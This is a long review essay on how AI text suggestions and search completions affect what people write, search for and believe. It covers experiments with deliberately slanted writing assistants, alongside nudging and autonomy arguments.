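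Using an automatic grammar checker, Agarwal and colleagues found that errors fell by similar amounts in both countries. This doesn't fit the explanation that the model just corrected the grammar of people writing in a second language. They also measured lexical diversity, the number of different words divided by the total. Indians had used a slightly less varied vocabulary than Americans, but the difference disappeared with suggestions. Individual essays can therefore become richer in vocabulary while the essays as a group become more alike.

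The content changed too, at least in the paper's examples. An unaided essay on Diwali mentions worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family and lighting earthen lamps, while one written with suggestions has "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". The model's first proposal for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas. None of the 24 Indians who wrote unaided chose sushi, and three of the 36 with suggestions did. The share who wrote about Christmas was nearly the same, at 12.5% without suggestions and 13.9% with them. These numbers are too small to show that anyone's choice of topic changed, and most people kept typing when the model suggested pizza.

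Later work finds that other kinds of AI help also make people's writing and ideas more similar. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction, reviews several examples. Padmakumar and He found that different people's argumentative essays were more alike when they wrote with a model trained to follow instructions. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model made individual stories better but more similar to one another, and Anderson and colleagues found that people's ideas also became more similar when they brainstormed with AI help. Sourati and colleagues analyzed 880,000 texts and found that language models kept the core content intact but made the writing more uniform.

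Experiments lag behind current models. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) still used GPT-4o for its inline suggestions, with almost the same instructions as Agarwal and colleagues used. Today's much stronger models could learn a user's style from earlier messages, which should reduce convergence, but their suggestions are also more often worth accepting, which should increase it.

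### Search

Search completions come in an ordered list, and people choose those near the top more often than those further down. Part of the reason is that search engines put their best guesses first. The other part is position bias, the advantage that a completion gets from its place in the list, whatever it says. A common way to separate the two is to write the chance that someone chooses the completion in place *k* as a product:

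P(choose completion in place *k*) = P(look at place *k*) × P(choose it, having looked)

Whether people click a suggestion depends on whether they notice it and whether they find it relevant. Position mainly affects whether they notice it, but a click log records only the combined result. For example, when Buschek and colleagues offered six phrases to people writing emails, they selected the top one 5.8% of the time and the bottom one 1.6% of the time, but the list was sorted by likelihood, so the top phrase was usually the better guess.

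*An Eye-tracking Study of User Interactions with Query Auto Completion* (Hofmann et al., 2014) avoided this problem by controlling the quality of the ranking while recording where people looked. The bias towards the top suggestions was strong and stayed much the same whether the ranking was good or poor, so people do not read down the list and pick the best match. A search engine that moves a completion from sixth place to first will get more people to search for it, even if the number who had it in mind has not changed.

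In *On User Interactions with Query Auto-Completion* (2014), Mitra and colleagues found the same preference for suggestions higher in the list in logs from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They also found that people are most likely to use a completion after typing about half of the query, often at the end of a word. By then they have usually settled on a subject. A completion can still turn a search for a medicine into a search for its side effects, but it supplies the whole question less often than one might expect from seeing a list appear after two letters.

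The economist Seth Stephens-Davidowitz observed that about 10% fewer people asked an antisemitic question in the year after Google removed it from its completions. Comparing one year with the next can't separate the effect of the removal from the effects of everything else that changed. Interest in the subject may already have been falling, or news coverage of it may have declined. Companies also tend to remove a completion after someone has complained about it in public, and the publicity can lead curious people to type the question, which inflates the number of searches before the removal. A comparison with similar questions that Google had never suggested would help. Hiding the completion from a random group of users would be far better, but only Google can do that. Even if the removal caused the whole drop, around nine in ten of these searches went ahead without the completion.

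Robert Epstein and colleagues avoided the problem of comparing different years by running experiments. In *The Search Suggestion Effect* (2024), they showed people search suggestions about election candidates and varied whether the list included negative ones. Negative suggestions attracted far more clicks than neutral or positive ones. A search engine that hid negative suggestions for one candidate but not for the rival could therefore lead people to quite different searches. Epstein also makes strong claims about the effect on votes.

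The result about clicks fits what is known about how bad news attracts attention, but it doesn't show how much completions change real searches. The participants were in a simulation, choosing from lists the experimenters had written, and little depended on the answer. People who open a search engine usually have a question already. To find out how often a completion replaces that question, an experimenter would have to learn what people wanted to ask before showing them the list, or compare them with people who see no list.

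### Suggested prompts

There is even less evidence on chatbots. A brief search found no experiment that measures how suggested prompts change what people ask. This is strange, since random assignment would be easy and the companies that offer next-prompt suggestions must have the logs.

*DeliberationBench* (2026), a study of how chatbots influence users' views, comes close to testing this, though unintentionally. Participants who were asked to discuss a political topic found an opening message to the chatbot already in the text box, ready to edit or send. It said that they were taking part in a survey and wanted a discussion partner. The control group had no such message but also discussed other topics, such as travel destinations, so the effect of the ready-made message can't be separated from the effect of the topic.

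*Trapped by Expectations* (2025) reports that people who often use voice assistants tend to write chatbot prompts that resemble one another, like commands in a fixed format, while frequent ChatGPT users vary theirs more. As a remedy, it proposes prompt suggestions that encourage more varied language. These could make each person's prompts more varied, but if the suggestions all come from the same model, they could also make different people's prompts more alike, much as vocabulary became more alike in the essays from India.

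A suggested next prompt looks like a smart reply but works like a search query. If the results of the smart reply experiments carry over, most of its effect should come from people who accept it. If the results of the caption experiments also carry over, those people should make predictable requests somewhat more often than they would have without the suggestion, and add fewer details of their own. Nobody has tested either prediction.

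### Would people have written it anyway?

A suggestion that correctly guesses what the user was about to type changes only the number of keystrokes. A sceptic could therefore say that suggestions mostly save people from typing what they would have written anyway, and that a high acceptance rate just reflects good prediction.

People would probably have typed most of the accepted words anyway. In the caption experiment, about 55% of the words people typed without suggestions were ones the keyboard would have offered. With suggestions always visible, the share was 61%, an effect of roughly six percentage points. This net figure would miss cases where a writer replaced one common word with another, but it suggests that single-word suggestions have a modest effect on wording.

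But saved typing can't explain those six points or why the captions got shorter. People without suggestions had to type every letter, so they had the best reason to be brief, yet they wrote the longest captions.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) found that suggestions saved a much smaller share of people's writing time than the share of text they supplied, which suggests that they do more than replace typing. The study used logs from 1,291 people who had written a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without suggestions. The others had inline suggestions from a GPT-3 model that the experimenters had instructed to argue for one side. People with suggestions took about 31% of their text from the model but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 249 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on their screens for about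 110 seconds, and people seem to have spent at least 37 of those seconds reading and judging them.

That comparison is less decisive than it looks. Agarwal and colleagues' participants, who had a better model and wrote shorter texts, saved 30% to 35% of their time while taking about half of their words from the model. A person could also read a suggestion slowly and accept it because it matched exactly what they meant, which would leave the content unchanged. The topics people wrote about are more informative. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people without suggestions did, and people with the positive assistant wrote more about staying in touch and global connections. The assistants were assigned at random, so this difference can't come from what people already wanted to say. However, the model was instructed to take sides, which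 most products are not.

Bhat and colleagues also looked for effects on the text people typed themselves. Someone who had seen at least one suggestion on a topic had 1.65 times the odds of typing something of their own about it, and each further suggestion was associated with about two more self-typed words. But the model bases its suggestions on what the person has written so far, so someone who has just typed a sentence about bullying will see suggestions about bullying, and would probably have kept writing about it anyway. The cause could run in either direction, and Bhat and colleagues describe their work as "not strictly causal".

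They also interviewed 19 other writers while replaying their sessions to them. One recalled: "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Another said they would not have thought of misinformation and hate speech without the suggestions. People can be wrong about why they wrote something, but these accounts describe how a suggestion could affect someone who doesn't accept it.

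Hohenstein and colleagues measured tone, while Bhat and colleagues measured topics, so this result conflicts less than it seems to with the smart-reply experiments, where merely seeing suggestions changed little about the messages people typed. One of the interviewed writers disliked the assistant's cheerful suggestions about social media and began to argue against them, but still wrote about the topics they raised. A measure of tone would have missed this influence, because the text was as negative as the writer's own view.

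## Do suggestions change what people think?

To learn whether suggestions change people's opinions, researchers have to ask people what they think after they finish writing and compare their answers with those of people who wrote unaided. The essays alone can't show this, because people can write things they don't believe. Nearly all the direct evidence on inline suggestions comes from three experiments by overlapping teams, and in all three, opinions moved towards the assistant's side.

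### Essays about social media

The social media posts that Bhat and colleagues analysed come from an earlier experiment, which Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) report in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. In that experiment, 1,506 participants in the United States wrote posts in a mock-up of a Reddit discussion. The researchers randomly assigned them to write unaided, with an assistant whose suggestions favoured social media, or with one whose suggestions opposed it. In early trials, the suggestions tended to lose their slant when a writer argued strongly for the opposite view, so the researchers added a hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence to restore it. They wanted a strong slant because they were testing whether this kind of influence is possible at all.

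Other people then judged which side each sentence took. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. The effect on the essays was *d* = 0.5.

The assistants affected writers' opinions less than their essays. In a survey after the writing task, 35% of the unaided writers said social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant (*d* = 0.22). The critical assistant moved answers the other way by a similar amount (*d* = 0.19). Much of the slant in the essays therefore did not appear in the opinions the writers reported a few minutes later.

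Convenience explains some of that difference. People who finished in under 160 seconds wrote more slanted essays than people who took four to six minutes, although the slower writers' essays were still clearly slanted. The comparison is imperfect because accepting whole sentences also helps people finish quickly.

Jakesch and colleagues did not ask participants for their opinions before the experiment because they worried that asking would commit people to a position. Instead, they asked at the end what participants had believed before taking part. Those recollections also differed between the groups, by 14% of a standard deviation. Random assignment should have made the groups' earlier opinions about equal, so using the assistant seems to have changed how people remembered, or at least reported, their past views. The main comparison between groups is still sound, but any result that sorts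 people by their earlier opinion is less secure, including the finding that people accepted more suggestions from an assistant that agreed with them.

Only about 14% of participants guessed that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions, which makes it less likely that they simply gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Few noticed a slant. The share who said the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable was 10% among people whose reported earlier view matched the assistant's side and 30% among those on the opposite side.

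### A list of arguments and an earlier baseline

The 2023 experiment couldn't show whether suggestions have any effect beyond that of the arguments they contain. A good argument against social media may change a reader's mind wherever they read it. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), an article on the news site PsyPost, describes the design and includes an interview with Williams-Ceci.

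In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about the use of standardised tests in education. One group wrote unaided. A second had inline suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which was instructed to favour testing. A third read a fixed list of the model's arguments and then wrote without suggestions. The survey afterwards mixed the question about testing with questions on unrelated topics to disguise the purpose.

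People who wrote with suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than those who wrote without them. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the scale ran from 1 for "no" to 5 for "yes", with 3 for "not sure". An average difference of that size could mean that about half the group moved one step, such as from "not sure" to a mild yes, or that fewer people moved further.

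The list had a weaker effect than the suggestions. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the influence comes from people working the assistant's views into their own writing. This is plausible, but the two groups differed in other ways. The list appeared once, before anyone had started, and people could skim it. Suggestions kept appearing while people were looking for something to say, and each one continued the writer's own text. The difference might come from attention or repetition rather than from writing the arguments down. Showing another group the same suggestions at the same moments, with the Tab key disabled, would help separate these explanations.

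The second experiment used GPT-4 and four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms, and fracking. The assistant leaned conservative on some topics and liberal on others. In one example reported by Science News, a participant typed "In my view" and the model continued with a claim that the death penalty violates the Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution.

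The researchers had asked all 1,097 participants for their opinions weeks earlier. People who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier answers towards its side, while those who wrote unaided did not. Random assignment would have been enough to show a difference between the groups, but the earlier answers also show which group moved, without relying on people's memory of their former views. The topics also strengthen the evidence, because many people hold firmer views on the death penalty than on the overall merits of social media.

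### Warnings

Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected people to resist the assistant if they knew it was biased. In the second experiment, they warned some participants about the bias before the writing task and debriefed others right after it. Neither message reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team was "very surprised", because similar warnings have helped against misinformation.

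A warning beforehand only helps people who can recognise a slanted suggestion, and most participants apparently couldn't. About three quarters of those who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Acting on a debriefing is harder, because the person has to work out how much of their present opinion came from the assistant, usually without remembering exactly what they thought before. However, the experiment divided its participants among several conditions, so it could have missed a small benefit from either message.

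Warnings seem to work better in conversation. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested a chatbot that argued against misconceptions. Some people were told that the chatbot was politically biased. Without such a message, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points with a strong message about bias and 0.93 with a mild one. The messages reduced the chatbot's effect by roughly a quarter.

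The contrast may arise because people can see that an argument comes from a chatbot and discount it if they distrust the source, whereas a suggestion they accept becomes part of their own essay. The experiments also differed in topics, models and the wording of the messages, and any of these could explain the contrast instead.

### People who accepted nothing

In the first of the 2026 experiments, about 30% of the people shown suggestions accepted none. Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too, and Williams-Ceci suggested that "mere exposure to the suggestions may be enough". If so, declining suggestions does little to prevent them from influencing a user's opinions.

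The comparison between people who accepted no suggestions and people who wrote unaided is weaker evidence than the main result. The researchers randomly assigned who received suggestions, but participants chose whether to accept any. Those who accepted none may type faster, care more about the topic or have stronger opinions. The right comparison would be with unaided writers who would also have accepted none, but nobody can identify them.

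Comparing people who accepted no suggestions with people who wrote unaided could understate or overstate how far the first group's views moved. If people who disagree with an assistant accept fewer of its suggestions, as they appeared to in Jakesch and colleagues' data, those who accepted none would have started out further from the assistant's side than the average unaided writer, and the comparison would understate their shift. But people who already agree with the assistant and have plenty to say don't need its help either. If many of the people who accepted nothing were like that, the comparison would show a shift where none had happened.

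The overall average includes the 30% who accepted no suggestions, which is correct for a randomised experiment, but it doesn't show that their views changed. If their views hadn't changed at all, the other 70% would have had to move by about 0.7 points to produce an average of nearly half a point, which is quite possible.

The earlier baseline in the second experiment would allow a better test, because it gives a starting point for each person who accepted nothing. An even better test would show suggestions to a random group but prevent them from accepting any. Accepting nothing would then no longer reflect their opinions or habits, and any shift would have to come from seeing the suggestions.

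### Reactive writing

From their interviews with 19 writers, Bhat and colleagues built an account of how a suggestion could influence someone who feels free to refuse it. Reactive writing, as they call the process, has three stages:

- **Attention capture:** a suggestion appears when the writer pauses to think, and the writer reads it instead of continuing the thought.
- **Agreement-governed inclusion:** the writer asks "Do I agree with this?" rather than "What do I think about this?", and keeps whatever seems acceptable.
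- **Post-hoc personalisation:** the writer rewords the suggestion or adds examples from their own life, but usually keeps its main idea.

The second stage matters most for opinions, because people agree with many statements that they would not have thought of themselves or considered important. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". A writer can agree with every sentence in the resulting essay even though it misrepresents the overall balance of their views.

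Trust can make people even more willing to accept suggestions. Two participants said they read the first few in full, found them good, and then started pressing Tab without reading to the end. Others became increasingly annoyed, especially when the assistant disagreed with them.

Personalising a suggestion after accepting it could strengthen its influence on what the writer thinks. One participant accepted a suggested claim that social media connects people around the world, found it too vague, and added a personal experience to explain why it was true. Bhat and colleagues connect this to research on self-persuasion, in which arguments that people produce or develop themselves influence them more than other people's arguments. Participants also felt in control throughout, since they could always delete what they had accepted.

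These interviews are good evidence of what the process can feel like, but all 19 participants used an assistant whose suggestions favored one side and interrupted them often. The account may not apply as well to an assistant that is less opinionated or interrupts less. Some participants also resisted the suggestions, including a trained writer who typed quickly to keep them from appearing.

### What the logs add

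The 1,291 logged sessions come from the 2023 experiment, so the log analysis adds detail to the earlier result but does not replicate it. The averages of 31% of text accepted and 7.5% of time saved include a few people who accepted almost everything. But the mismatch between text accepted and time saved is similar for more typical writers. The median assisted writer took 25% of the text from the model and finished about 10% sooner than the median unaided writer.

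The logs also show a link between the topics the model suggested and the topics people wrote about. For someone who had seen at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in the essay were 3.97 times as high. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds = p / (1 − p)

If a topic appears in 20% of essays by people who never saw it suggested, its odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 3.97 gives odds of about 0.99, which is a probability of about 50%. The suggestion would then make the topic about 2.5 times as likely to appear, rather than four times.

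Accepted text accounts for part of this figure, because anyone who accepts a sentence about bullying has an essay that mentions bullying. In the same example, the odds ratio of 1.65 for self-typed text would mean a rise from 20% to 29%.

Even the smaller figure may overstate the model's influence, because the original experiment provides direct evidence that writers influenced the suggestions. Raters judged that 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested supported its assigned side, but only 62% of its endings for sentences writers had begun did, even though the researchers had given the model hidden instructions to stay on that side. Writers probably influenced the topic of the suggestions at least as much as the side they supported, so this influence must explain part of the link between suggested and self-typed topics.

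An experiment could remove this problem by assigning each writer random topics and having the model suggest them regardless of the text so far. If writers assigned "loneliness" then typed more about loneliness than writers assigned "misinformation", the suggestions would be the cause. Some suggestions would fit the text badly and be easier to ignore, so the experiment would probably underestimate the effect of a normal assistant.

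### Why would writing change an opinion?

Williams-Ceci named three possible explanations to Dolan. In cognitive dissonance, people notice that what they wrote conflicts with what they believe, and change the belief to reduce the conflict. In self-perception, people work out what they think partly from what they have written, as they might infer someone else's views from an essay. In biased scanning, writing brings one side's arguments to mind, and people can still recall them easily when they take the survey. This resembles the selective accessibility explanation of anchoring. A simpler explanation is that people found the arguments convincing.

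These explanations predict different things about who should change their mind and what should prevent it.

| Explanation | Who should move most | What should weaken the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing arguments | People who hadn't met the arguments before | Using arguments that people already know |
| Dissonance | People who disagreed but accepted suggestions anyway | Letting people disown the text, for example as the machine's work |
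| Self-perception | People without a settled opinion | Reminding people of the opinion they gave earlier |
| Biased scanning | People who thought about the suggestions, whether or not they accepted any | Asking for arguments on the other side before the survey |

The weaker effect of the fixed list suggests that convincing arguments are not the whole explanation. Jakesch and colleagues offer another reason to doubt this explanation. In their experiment, essays leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, but if arguments were gradually convincing the writers, the essays should lean further as they go on. However, this measures the essays rather than the writers' opinions, and someone could accept a slanted first sentence while still changing their mind slowly.

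If people who accepted no suggestions really did change their views, biased scanning becomes a more likely explanation, since it doesn't require anyone to accept a suggestion. The other two explanations would still be possible, because the suggestions may have prompted those people to type arguments of their own. They could then have felt uncomfortable about the slanted essay they had written, or drawn conclusions from it.

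The failed debriefing is weak evidence against self-perception. People who infer an opinion from their own essay should trust the essay less after learning that the assistant had a slant. However, most participants denied that the assistant had influenced them, and people who think an essay reflects their own views have no reason to discount it.

Jakesch and colleagues also considered whether people might agree with the assistant out of something like politeness, as they might with a human partner. Participants' comments gave no sign that they felt obliged to agree. Most participants, including many who disagreed with the assistant, credited it with expertise, so some may have treated its suggestions as well-informed advice.

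The baseline opinions from the second 2026 experiment could help to separate dissonance from self-perception. Dissonance should most affect people who disagree with the assistant, while self-perception should most affect people who are undecided. But on a five-point scale, someone at the opposite end from the assistant can move four points towards its position, and someone in the middle can move only two. Opponents could therefore show the largest movement just because they start further away. A finer scale, or a question about how certain people are, would make the comparison fairer.

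How designers should respond depends on why suggestions change opinions. If biased scanning is responsible, asking people to consider the other side might undo the effect, and removing the Tab shortcut for accepting suggestions would do little. If the effect depends on accepted text, making suggestions harder to accept should reduce it. If people are simply learning good arguments, the only obvious problem is that they saw just one side.

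### Assistants that nobody slanted

Most writing assistants aren't instructed to take a side, but they can still slant what people write. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) estimates the slant that several ordinary models add on each topic when they draft or improve social media posts, and compares it with the opinions in their answers to direct questions.

Using a model may also make people's writing more neutral. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a chatbot based on GPT-4o mini to use however they liked. Essays by people who relied on it heavily were nearly 70% more likely to be neutral on the question. But these people chose to rely on it, and someone with no view about money and happiness has more reason to let a chatbot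 write the essay and would probably have written a neutral one anyway.

*Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer results because it used random assignment. The researchers asked 123 students to write a career plan for a fictional student, whose biography was identical except for a male or female name and pronouns. Some wrote unaided, some used a chatbot with a neutral instruction, and some used a chatbot instructed to follow gender stereotypes. A classifier measured the share of sentences in each plan that described the person as independent, ambitious or successful. That share was higher for men than for women by 24 percentage points with the biased chatbot, 12 points without help, and 3 points with the neutral chatbot.

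The neutral chatbot therefore added no measurable bias and may have reduced the students' own, although with about 20 essays in each group the reduction could easily be chance. The chatbot had also been instructed to judge people only by their experience and skills, so it wasn't an ordinary assistant. Hossain and colleagues discuss a 2023 study by Wambsganss and others that found no gender bias in students' peer reviews after they used a writing assistant. That assistant's suggestions had no measurable bias for the students to pick up. The result supports the idea that the direction of suggestions matters, but it doesn't show that people resist slanted ones.

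These studies measured what people wrote, not what they believed afterwards. There seems to be no published experiment that measures writers' opinions after they use ordinary inline suggestions, and no published null result on the opinions of writers who use slanted ones.

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on ordinary assistants. In the main study, 1,501 people in Britain wrote paragraphs about political proposals, then received a version from Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT and edited it until it reflected their opinion. They left 77% of these versions unchanged. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs were which rated the writers' views 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and the writers 7.8 points more confident, when they read the AI versions.

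Writers nevertheless preferred the AI version in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. The model may have put their view more clearly, or reading a confident version may have made them more confident. Asking them again after the editing how far they agreed with the proposal would have helped to distinguish these possibilities. In a follow-up study, showing people pop-up notices that AI tends to make opinions look more extreme did not change how often they edited the AI text or how often they preferred it.

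When Röttger and colleagues showed paragraphs to 7,996 new readers, the AI versions moved readers' views by 1.41 points more on a 100-point scale than the human ones did. The difference is small, but it shows that even an assistant that doesn't change its user's opinion could change other people's, by making the user more persuasive. If the assistant also makes the user sound more extreme, readers will be responding to a position that the user doesn't quite hold.

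### How far the results reach

The three opinion experiments measured people's views shortly after a single writing session, so they can't show how long the change lasts. Jakesch and colleagues thought the change they found was probably temporary. If people were adjusting their answers to match an essay they had just finished, or recalling arguments they had just read, the effect might be gone within a week. Researchers could check this with little extra work by asking the same people again a month later.

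None of the experiments tested repeated use, but real users see suggestions every day, which could make the effect larger or smaller. Small shifts might add up, or people might learn to ignore the opinions an assistant suggests. The assistant might also adapt to each user's opinions and stop suggesting others.

The setting probably made people easier to influence. Participants in the social media experiment earned $1.50 for about six minutes' work on a topic the researchers had chosen. They had little reason to defend a position and some reason to finish quickly. Someone who writes to a newspaper about fracking has picked the subject because they already have an opinion. But much everyday writing is also quick and half-hearted.

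The models were GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all far weaker than those in use in late 2026. A current model could write more persuasive suggestions and argue for its assigned side more consistently. It would also be better at working out what a writer wants to say, so it would steer people less unless someone had instructed it to steer them.

Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind all three experiments, told Science News that to flip an election, "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". A small average shift across millions of users could affect that many people, but it would have to last until election day and be large enough to change votes as well as survey answers. The assistant would also have to lean the same way for most of its users, on a subject they write about with suggestions switched on. A company could deliberately slant its assistant in one direction, but the experiments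 give no evidence on whether the effect would last or change anyone's vote.

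## Do suggestions reduce the user's autonomy?

People in the opinion experiments could refuse every suggestion, but their views still shifted. Whether they lost autonomy depends on what the word means. It can mean having options that nobody has removed or penalised, endorsing one's actions on reflection, or choosing for reasons that come from one's own thinking.

Suppose a parent is writing to a school that plans to start lessons an hour earlier. The parent is worried about the bus, which doesn't run that early. After the words "An earlier start would", the assistant suggests "leave teenagers short of sleep". The parent hadn't thought of this but agrees that it matters, presses Tab, and writes the rest of the letter about sleep.

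The suggestion removed none of the parent's options, and the parent would probably defend the sentence the next day. But the letter's main reason came from the assistant, and the bus may never come up. Collins, in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes a similar distinction that the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch made in 2010. They argued that setting a default hardly affects people's freedom to choose any of the alternatives, but that it reduces their control over their own evaluation and deliberation when it pushes them by means other than rational persuasion.

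The parent's case is harder to judge than a default because the suggestion contains a reason. People get most of their reasons from others, and a friend might have made the same point about sleep, so being the source of one's reasons can't require inventing them. It is more sensible to require that people weigh a reason against others before acting on it. After a friend's remark, the parent still has to decide whether to use the point and how much to emphasize it. The suggestion is already written as part of the letter, so the parent may consider only whether it is true, as the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed often did.

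### Is an easy refusal enough?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudges with the economist Richard Thaler, thinks it is pointless to object to nudges in general because something always shapes people's choices, even if it is only the weather. In *The Ethics of Nudging*, Sunstein (2015) recommends objecting to particular nudges instead. Sunstein (2024) adds that every website has a design that affects what people choose. Similarly, television viewers are more likely to choose channel 2 or 3 than channel 150 or 200, even when switching takes almost no effort. Sunstein thinks a convincing ethical objection to a nudge is highly unlikely if it has a legitimate aim and is fully transparent and open to public scrutiny. He makes an exception for manipulation, especially when people haven't consented to it.

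The suggestion about sleep does well by these standards. It appears in plain view, its purpose is to save typing, and the parent can refuse it by typing something else.

This defence has two problems. First, the television example also shows that people can be free to refuse a nudge and still follow it. Second, a cafeteria has to put its food in some order, but a text box doesn't have to contain a sentence. Although an empty box favours people who type quickly and write easily, it doesn't favour sleep over the bus. Some design is inevitable, but proposing content is a choice, and designers who make it need a reason.

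The system is also only partly transparent. The parent can see the proposed words but not the candidates that the system scored and discarded. Similarly, Smart Reply users couldn't know that its model alone would often have suggested no negative replies.

### Suggestions that adapt

The legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016) argues in *'Hypernudge'* that nudges driven by data are much more powerful than the ones Thaler and Sunstein wrote about. She compares a speed hump with Google Maps. The hump slows down every vehicle, including ambulances. Google Maps leaves drivers free to go where they like, but when a driver ignores a direction, it soon gives another based on the car's new position and live traffic data. Such systems respond to the individual's behaviour, send data back to the designer, and adjust to trends across the population. A single change can affect millions of people at once.

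Text suggestions fit this description well. If the parent ignores the point about sleep, another suggestion will appear a few words later. In the experiment with Indian and American writers, the 65 people who had suggestions saw about 185 each. Any one of them is easy to refuse, but a writer has to stay attentive throughout to refuse all the unwanted ones.

In Yeung's account, the clearest example of an autonomous decision is one that people can justify by reasons they have "identified and endorsed". The parent endorsed the reason about sleep, but the assistant identified it.

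Yeung also doubts that notice and consent can solve the problem. Few people read privacy policies, and by one estimate reading them all would take 244 hours a year. If a cafeteria put up a sign explaining that it displays healthy food prominently so that customers will choose it, Yeung thinks the nudge might be less deceptive but would probably also be less effective. The opinion experiments suggest that disclosure could protect users of writing assistants even less. Warning people about an assistant's bias did not reduce its influence, so a company could disclose a slant and still benefit from it.

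The comparison with Google Maps has a weakness, though. The driver chooses the destination, and the system adapts its directions to get there. An assistant that had learned from the parent's earlier letters might have suggested a sentence about the bus instead of sleep. Adapting to people makes a system better at steering them, but also better at working out what they already want. The goal the designer trains the system to achieve matters more than whether it adapts. If the goal is for users to accept suggestions, the sentence about sleep counts as a success whether or not it was what the parent most wanted to say.

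### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence people's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Manipulation can cost people money, but they consider the harm to autonomy deeper.

On this account, secrecy matters because people can't allow for an influence that has been deliberately hidden from them. Someone who reads an advertisement can allow for the seller's motive without understanding the psychology behind the advertisement, as long as their ordinary assumptions about its purpose are correct.

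The parent knows that the grey words are a machine's suggestion for finishing the sentence. If the model suggested mentioning sleep because people who write such letters often do, nobody has manipulated the parent. It would be manipulation if a company that sells sleep aids had secretly paid for the suggestion, even though the parent would see the same words, agree with them for the same reason and send the same letter.

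The definition is therefore more useful for identifying wrongdoing than for measuring what the writer has lost. A product that secretly worked like the slanted assistants in the opinion experiments would meet it. Most ordinary ghost text doesn't, but even without manipulation it can weaken people's role as the source of their reasons. For example, a writer may base a letter on a suggested reason without weighing it against others.

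### Whose text does it feel like?

Researchers can't easily measure where a person's reasons came from, so they mostly ask people how the writing felt. Many measure psychological ownership, the feeling that a text is one's own.

*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) reports two studies, with 30 and 96 participants. Participants did not consider themselves the owners or authors of text that an AI had generated for them, but they didn't publicly declare the AI as its author. They felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text. They were more willing to attribute ownership to a ghostwriter they believed was human than to an AI, although they gave similar reasons for leaving either one uncredited.

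The effect of suggestions also depends on how much text the AI proposes at once. Dhillon, Golub and Molaei (2024), in *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 131 people to respond to argumentative prompts without help, with next-sentence suggestions and with next-paragraph suggestions. Paragraph suggestions improved quality and the number of words written per minute, especially for people who don't write regularly, but sentence suggestions did not significantly improve either. Participants' sense of ownership and satisfaction fell moderately when they used the tools.

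Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, measured how ghost text affects people's sense of ownership over their writing. In their experiment, 176 people wrote an email unaided, a proposal with ordinary suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from a "coach" called Emma. GPT-4o supplied the suggestions one sentence at a time, and only when people asked. On a seven-point scale, ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. People found the assisted tasks about 0.9 points less demanding on a similar scale, and took about 30% of their text from the model.

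The drop in ownership may not be entirely due to the suggestions, because each kind of help came with a different kind of document. People might feel less attached to a proposal than to an email even if they write both themselves.

The experiment gives better evidence on matching a writer's style. A random half of the participants supplied a writing sample, which the system used to adapt its suggestions to their tone, formality and sentence structure. Their sense of ownership was 0.43 points higher than that of the other participants, even though about five percentage points more of their text came from the model. Without a sample, the suggestions tended towards stock phrases such as "leverage my technical expertise and innovative mindset". Supplying the sample may itself have made the help feel more personal, but the better fit probably explains at least part of the difference.

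Another kind of personalisation had the opposite effect. In *AI Personalization Paradox*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 46 people to read two newspaper articles with opposing views and write an argumentative essay. Everyone could request suggestions from GPT-4.1, which drew on the full articles for one group and only on the passages each person had highlighted for the other.

| Average per person | Full articles | Highlights only |
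|---|---|---|
| Share of the essay left as the AI wrote it | 71% | 92% |
| Edits | 1,847 | 588 |
| Felt autonomy (1 to 7) | 5.38 | 4.39 |
| Felt ownership (1 to 7) | 4.80 | 3.72 |

People in the second group highlighted 45% of the reading material, compared with 5% in the first, apparently to give the AI more to work with. The difference of almost one point in felt autonomy shows that the way a system gives help can matter a good deal, at least in a small experiment. Because both groups used AI, the difference doesn't measure how much AI help reduces autonomy compared with writing unaided.

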